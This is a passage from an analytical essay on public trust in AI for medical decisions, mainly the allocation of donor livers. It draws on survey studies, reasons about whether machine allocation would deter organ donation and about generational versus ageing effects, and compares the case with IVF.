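People's preferences also depend on whether they know how accurate the machine is. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 Americans in December 2024 to imagine having a rash. Each person saw six pairs of clinic visits and chose one visit from each pair. Every visit used AI for the initial diagnosis, but the visits varied at random in the AI's accuracy, the data behind it, who had approved it, and whether a clinician was present.

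Bracic and colleagues found that accuracy had the largest effect on people's choices. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was more accurate than a specialist than if it was less accurate than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, approval by the federal regulator 11.1 and certification by the local hospital 7.8.

That conclusion depends on starting from an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, and few hospitals would knowingly use one. Improving the AI from there to as good as a general practitioner accounted for 19.1 of the 32.5 points. Improving it further, to better than a specialist, added another 13.4, less than involving a clinician did. If the effects add up, which the study wasn't designed to test, people would choose the less accurate AI with a clinician over the more accurate AI alone.

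So people may give up some accuracy to have a human present. But a clinician can also examine the rash properly, answer questions and treat other problems, so people may have wanted better care rather than a human decision for its own sake. Seeing one patient about a rash also doesn't prevent another patient from being seen.

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024), about 9,000 Americans compared pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic, each shown with its error rates. For some participants, the decisions were about which defendants to release before trial, and for others, they were about bank loans. On average, participants preferred humans even after the researchers accounted for error rates, though preferences varied widely.

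People still cared a lot about errors. They were 1.1 percentage points less likely to choose a decision-maker for each extra percentage point in the rate of crime by defendants who should have stayed in jail. They cared much less about equal treatment. Closing a 20-point gap between the rates at which white and minority defendants were wrongly jailed mattered to them about as much as lowering both rates by three points. This was true for both human and algorithmic decision-makers.

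The same method could measure how much the public values having a human allocate livers. Suppose people were six percentage points more likely to choose a decision-maker if it was human, and one point less likely for each extra death per 1,000 livers. On average, they would accept about six extra deaths per 1,000 livers to have a human decide. A government could learn from this whether voters would tolerate 20 extra deaths, but not whether it would be right to tolerate them.

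### Whether fewer people would donate

If machine allocation put people off donating, it could lead to more deaths even if it allocated livers better. Kourounis and colleagues list this among the ethical problems that transplant services need to study. In the British survey, 10.5% of respondents (18 people) agreed that they would be less likely to donate if AI helped allocate livers, while 72.7% disagreed. Allowing for chance, the true share who agree could be from about 6% to 15%.

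Even a small drop in donations could cancel out the machine's advantage. In the earlier example of 1,000 livers, 900 recipients survive the year if a committee chooses and 910 if a machine does. If switching to the machine meant 11 fewer livers, about 900 of the remaining 989 recipients would survive. Donations could fall that much if only one in ten of those who said they would be less likely to donate actually refused.

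There are reasons to doubt that using AI would reduce donation. People who said they would be "less likely" to donate might still do so, and, as Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out, some of the 18 might not have donated anyway. The statement also didn't let respondents say that AI would make them more likely to donate, though someone who suspects doctors of favouring their own patients might feel that way.

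Stated attitudes to donation in Britain have been fairly steady. *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour* draws on a survey that NHSBT repeated 12 times in England between 2015 and 2022. During that period the law changed to treat adults as willing donors unless they had opted out. About 80% of people supported donation both before and after the change, apart from a dip of about two points in November 2021. New ranking software might not change support much either, given that a law affecting every potential donor hardly did.

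But far fewer people, 56%, said they were willing to donate their own organs. Another 25% would consider it, and the rest were unsure or unwilling. More recently, Tan, Cruse and colleagues (2026), in *Willing to Donate?*, found that 73% of 505 British adults were likely or willing to donate in one of the situations they described. The questions differed, so the figures don't show a rise in willingness. Many people are still undecided, and they might be the easiest to put off donating.

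A scandal would probably damage trust more than the software itself would. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues cite an article on the German case in which doctors falsified records to move their own patients up the waiting list. Donations fell after the news broke in 2012. The doctors' dishonesty caused that loss of trust, and a ranking program would not have prevented it, because doctors could have given the program the same false records.

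### Young and old

One comparison suggests that people who grew up with AI mind it less. *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging* reports that 66% of 146 parents and carers would want a doctor or nurse to check a child's scan even if AI were better at reading it. Parents and carers leaned towards a human check more strongly than young people in an earlier survey, with average scores on this question of 3.89 and 3.51 out of 5.

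Age may not explain the difference between the parents and the young people. A parent answers on behalf of a child and would feel responsible if the AI made a mistake. A 40-year-old without children might have answered as the young people did. Age is also hard to separate from role in the French transplant survey. More than three-quarters of its patients were over 50 and about half of its professionals were 35 or younger, but the two groups' average opinions of AI were less than half a point apart. The professionals also knew more about AI, and in both groups people who knew more tended to like it more. A difference between professionals and patients could hide a difference between young and old, or the other way round.

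Young people also have reasons to be warier than older people. The British liver score tends to rank a 60-year-old ahead of a 30-year-old, so a young adult who has read about Sarah Meredith has more reason than an older one to distrust software rankings. Younger people will also live longer with whatever system their country adopts. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has also had many chances to notice its mistakes.

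Differences between generations may also reflect politics. In the experiments on AI verdicts, people with more liberal views trusted the verdicts more and were more willing to act on them. If one generation is more liberal than another, a survey could show a gap between them that has nothing to do with growing up around machines.

Small surveys can't settle whether younger people have different preferences. If 50 of the people in the British liver survey were under 35, chance alone could move that group's result by about 13 percentage points either way. Researchers would need roughly 400 people in each of two age groups to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between them.

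### Why one survey cannot show a generational change

Suppose that in a large 2026 survey, 70% of 25-year-olds, 55% of 45-year-olds and 40% of 65-year-olds say they would accept a machine ranking liver patients. There are at least two possible explanations. People may grow warier as they get older, which is an ageing effect, or people born more recently may be more accepting and stay that way for life, which is a cohort effect. A 25-year-old in 2026 was born in about 2001, so a single survey can't show whether their view comes from their age or from when they were born.

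A third influence is events that affect everyone at once, such as a scandal or a great medical success. These can raise or lower the figures at every age, and a single survey has no earlier figures for comparison. The table shows how the same results in 2026 could be followed by very different results 20 years later.

| Age when surveyed | 2026 | 2046, if people grow warier with age | 2046, if each generation keeps its view | 2046, if people grow warier with age and a scandal costs 20 points |
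|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70% | 70% | Unknown | 50% |
| 45 | 55% | 55% | 70% | 35% |
| 65 | 40% | 40% | 55% | 20% |

A government that expected opposition to disappear as older generations die would be right only in the fourth column. In the third column, each new group of 65-year-olds holds the same views as the last. The views of 25-year-olds in 2046 are unknown in the fourth column because nobody has surveyed that generation yet.

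A second survey in 2046 would help, because researchers could question people born in 2001 again at age 45. The simplest explanation would be ageing if 55% of them then accepted the machine, or a cohort effect if 70% still did.

But the simplest explanation could be wrong. Suppose people's acceptance falls by 15 points over 20 years of ageing, while good experiences with machines raise it by 15 points at every age over the same period. Acceptance would stay at 70% among people born in 2001 and 55% among those born in 1981, exactly as if each generation had kept its view. Researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart with more surveys of the same kind, because someone's age is always the year of the survey minus the year of birth.

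Other evidence can help tell the explanations apart. If acceptance drops at every age between two surveys six months apart, ageing can't be the cause, because nobody has aged much. Researchers could also compare countries that introduced similar systems at different times. The questions would have to stay the same, and even that might not be enough, because "AI" probably meant something different to the people in the British liver survey than it does to people who have since used a chatbot.

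### Earlier changes of mind

Support in the English donation survey was about 80% at the start and about the same seven years later, so acceptance of medical technology may not always grow with time. The survey also covers too short a period to show much about generations, since someone who was 25 at the start was only 32 at the end.

The 2015 survey is an imperfect guide to attitudes to machines. Surgeons had been transplanting organs for decades by then, so most people had had time to form a view. The survey also asked about giving an organ after death, whereas someone who accepts a machine's ranking might miss out on a liver they need.

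In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a better example of a practice that went from strange to ordinary. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England in 1978. Critics had feared that conceiving children in a laboratory would harm them or lead people to treat them as products. IVF is now routine, and many adults have friends or relatives who were conceived with it.

Some of the fears about IVF were predictions, and people could check them by watching the children grow up. Fears that an allocation machine will be biased or miss important facts are also predictions, and a good record could dispel them if somebody can measure what happened to the patients the machine ranked low. But the complaint that no person answers for a refusal would be just as true after 30 years of excellent results, because it isn't a prediction.

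The two cases also differ in who can avoid the technology. A couple who object to IVF don't have to use it, and their refusal doesn't affect anyone else's treatment. Liver patients can't opt out of a shared ranking in the same way. The majority's growing comfort with IVF therefore had little effect on people who still disliked it, but a majority comfortable with machine ranking imposes it on everyone else.

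### What a later generation's ease would prove

If hardly anyone in 2060 minds a machine deciding who gets a liver, that may or may not show that today's objectors were mistaken, depending on what they object to.

Someone who objects today because they expect the machine to make worse decisions would be wrong if it made better ones. The evidence for this would be the good results rather than public comfort, because people could be just as comfortable with a machine that had a serious fault they had never heard of. The American liver formula underrated women's need for more than 20 years, and feeling comfortable with it during that time didn't make anyone right about it.

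An objection based on how a refusal feels is different because it depends on patients' reactions, which may change. If patients in 2026 feel degraded when software turns them down, they suffer a real harm, and hospitals have a reason to avoid causing it. The objection would no longer apply in 2060 if patients had stopped feeling this way by then.

The moral claim that patients are owed a human decision, whether or not they want one, is the hardest to test, because people can get used to being wronged. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors hid cancer diagnoses from their patients, and many patients expected nothing else, but their acceptance didn't make the practice right. Someone who thinks that a patient deserves a person who can answer for a refusal could likewise argue that machine decisions would still be wrong in 2060, even if patients were content with them by then.

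Defenders of human decisions sometimes appeal to the fact that most people want them, as Tasioulas does when he sees wisdom in offenders who prefer a human judge. But if people's discomfort with machine decisions today counts in favor of human ones, then people becoming content with machine decisions later would have to count against human ones. Defenders could reply that a preference counts for more when people hold it for good reasons. This seems right, but it applies equally to today's preferences and later ones.

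It matters how people change their minds. The most convincing change would be among people who knew the arguments for human decisions, had seen how the machine performed, and could explain why they no longer minded. A change that came only from habit would be much weaker evidence. The third experiment by Landes and colleagues gives some reason to expect change from habit. An LLM's moral recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People who take advice in this way could grow comfortable with machine decisions without ever considering whether they should.

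John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. By that test, neither today's generation nor that of 2060 is well placed to compare human and machine decisions, since few people today have had a capable AI refuse them a transplant, and perhaps few in 2060 will have had a committee do so. Patients who have experienced both would be better judges, such as those whom a hospital once chose for a liver and who later needed another under the British allocation score. There can't be many of them, and researchers would need to find them soon.

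Wide acceptance could also make a policy more legitimate without making it right. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues say that public support, if larger studies confirm it, would give the use of AI in liver allocation democratic legitimacy. That is a good reason for a government to consult the public before it changes the rules and again later, but people who need livers now can't wait for opinion to settle. If a 60-year-old would find a machine's refusal degrading, that should count in how the hospital treats them this year, whatever younger generations come to think.
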